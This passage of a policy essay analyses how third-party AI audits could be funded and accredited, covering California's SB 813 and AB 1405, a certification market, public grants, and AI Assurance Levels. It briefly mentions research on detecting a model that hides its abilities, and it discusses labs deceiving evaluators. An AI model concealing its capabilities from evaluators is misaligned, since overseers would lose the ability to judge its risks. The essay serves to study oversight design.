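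That rule prevents outright bribery but not ordinary conflicts of interest. A verifier paid the same fee whatever it finds still knows that an unfavorable finding may lose it next year's contract. The agency must consider how applicants manage financial conflicts, so it could limit how much of a verifier's income comes from one lab. It should do so, because the law lets developers choose among the verifiers. Developers can also influence the standards, since the law requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

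The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) included a 12-month wait before an auditor could take such a job, but lawmakers dropped it. An auditor who hopes to work for the company soon after the audit has much the same reason to be lenient as one already negotiating.

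OpenAI supported both laws, and the Business Software Alliance opposed them because it feared a separate set of rules for California, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The laws impose few obligations on OpenAI, since SB 813 doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) sees them as groundwork for later requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

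A private market for testing less dangerous AI risks is already forming. In October, the main American accountants' association and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certification. The certification, which Bramwell (2026) describes in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* as a review of business risk, includes retesting AI agents every quarter. Businesses will pay to know whether an agent might leak their customers' data, but they have much less reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help a stranger make a pathogen. A market alone will therefore probably neglect that test.

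### Direct public grants

A government can pay for a safety test even if no customer wants it. Under a grant program, a public agency would choose evaluators through open competition, and they would have no obligations to the labs. Grants also suit slow work, such as writing good biology questions or finding new ways to detect a model that hides its abilities.

The agency could still favor research that pleases the administration, as NSF's cancellations of existing grants showed. Having several funders would reduce this risk, particularly if some were abroad. Unlike the clearinghouse, a grant program couldn't offer access to closed models.

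Governments and donors have committed the following sums to evaluators and their tools. These sums cover different periods and purposes, so their total would mean little.

| Recipient | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026 | Sources other than frontier labs |
| AVERI | $7.5 million by January 2026, toward a target of $13 million | Donors |
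| CAISI | $10 million a year | US government |
| AISI | About eight times CAISI's budget | UK government |
| NDIF | $9 million grant | NSF |
| Inspect Evals | £53,000 for three months of 2025 | AISI |

AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini in an enclave, had $13 million that was meant to support 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. That is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, five companies each paying $10 million into a pooled fund could support about 108 people for a year. The PCAOB alone has about 800 staff, which Miles Brundage says in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* is probably more than the whole field of AI assurance.

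The money is also concentrated. METR's commitments are more than five times AVERI's target. Evaluators can become dependent on donors too. AVERI's donors include AIUC, which sells AI certification and so benefits if audits become common, and Fathom, which takes no money from corporations but promotes a particular policy. AVERI would be wise to disclose these ties whenever it recommends rules for auditors.

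### What an audit should establish

All of these designs need some standard for the auditors. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and work under standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They would also require a waiting period for people moving between a lab and an auditor, in either direction. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they examine.

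Auditors would choose their own measures of safety instead of only confirming the company's. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses internally, and cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction. Each conclusion would state its assumptions and lapse once they no longer held, because an update to a model can make last month's report misleading.

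To show how much confidence an audit deserves, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly speak about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and looks at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading labs.
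- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust. It isn't yet feasible, technically or organizationally.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

The levels would stop a company from presenting a narrow test as a full audit. Changing who pays would not solve every problem, because a lab could still deceive a perfectly independent evaluator with AAL-1 access. Brundage and colleagues want governments, donors and companies to fund research on the higher levels. The embedded assessments at OpenAI have some features of AAL-2, but that label is hard to apply because OpenAI controls what the assessors see.

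Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organizations, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to gain from more auditing. But the rules they propose would also restrict their employers, which makes the proposal more credible.

The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a more basic objection, that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If outsiders must prove that a model is dangerous, a company can release it whenever they fail to. That is a serious fault in how companies often use evaluations, but an audit could instead require the company to state why its model is safe. The auditor could then refuse to confirm the claim if the evidence was too weak.

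### Accreditation for a university group

The paperwork would probably cost the biology team less than the preparation. California's definition of an AI auditor includes academic institutions. An earlier version of SB 813 would have let the state charge applicants and designated verifiers a fee (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), but the final law has no such clause. AB 1405 does impose an annual registration fee, which the state agency will set. The team wouldn't need to register to study a public chatbot for its own research, because the requirement covers audits done for someone else to check compliance with state law.

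Security, record-keeping, insurance and legal advice are likely to cost more, and these fixed costs would again burden small groups most. Strict accreditation could therefore leave the work to a few large firms, even if it were formally open to everyone. Koivula and Tlaie's requirement that assessors have a track record in attacking models would also make it hard for newcomers to start.

Brundage and colleagues offer two ways around this. They want tiered accreditation with specialty endorsements, so the team might qualify to test biological risks without knowing about power grids. They would also let organizations form consortia or hire subcontractors, so a large evaluator could handle the contract and the security while the biologists wrote the questions and graded the answers. The clearinghouse seems the most promising of the four designs for a university, because it is meant to fund new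 entrants and could send them work. In a market of licensed verifiers, the team would have to find its own customers among the labs.

Accreditors also need to know what makes an evaluation good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. A detailed standard could keep evaluators using today's flawed methods, while a vague one would let almost anyone qualify.

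The UK government took a gradual approach to this problem in its roadmap for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for certifying individual professionals, and promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Certifying people first would suit universities, since a biologist could qualify without the whole department becoming an audit firm. But it wouldn't show an AI lab that the department's computers were secure.

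### Developers who decline

If the fee is opt-in, the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out, and their absence raises the cost for the rest. If a clearinghouse had fixed costs of $30 million a year, five labs could cover them for $6 million each. If two left, the other three would each pay $10 million, which might persuade a third to leave.

A pooled fund has the same weakness, because a company can refuse to pay into it. If each company's contribution were based on its own spending, a refusal would shrink the fund instead of raising the other companies' shares. California's law explicitly lets developers choose not to use verifiers. Public grants don't depend on developers' fees, so researchers could still test a reluctant company's public products, but only with the access any customer has.

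Lawmakers could reward companies that join. Under an early draft of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model, unless the injured person showed otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The final law instead makes an audit done to a recognized standard relevant in court but not conclusive.

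Governments could also refuse to buy models that haven't passed an audit, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and insurers could charge unaudited companies more. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that insurance will be easy to arrange, because one AI failure could cause losses worldwide at once. Purchasing rules are simpler, but a lab with enough private customers could ignore them.

The only sure way to charge every frontier lab is to make the fee compulsory. Public companies must already fund the PCAOB this way. Congress could apply the same rule to developers above a certain size and require them to accept the evaluator that the clearinghouse assigns. Until then, the clearinghouse could spend part of its fees on testing the public models of labs that stay out, and publish the results. A lab that thought the results unfair could join and give evaluators better access.
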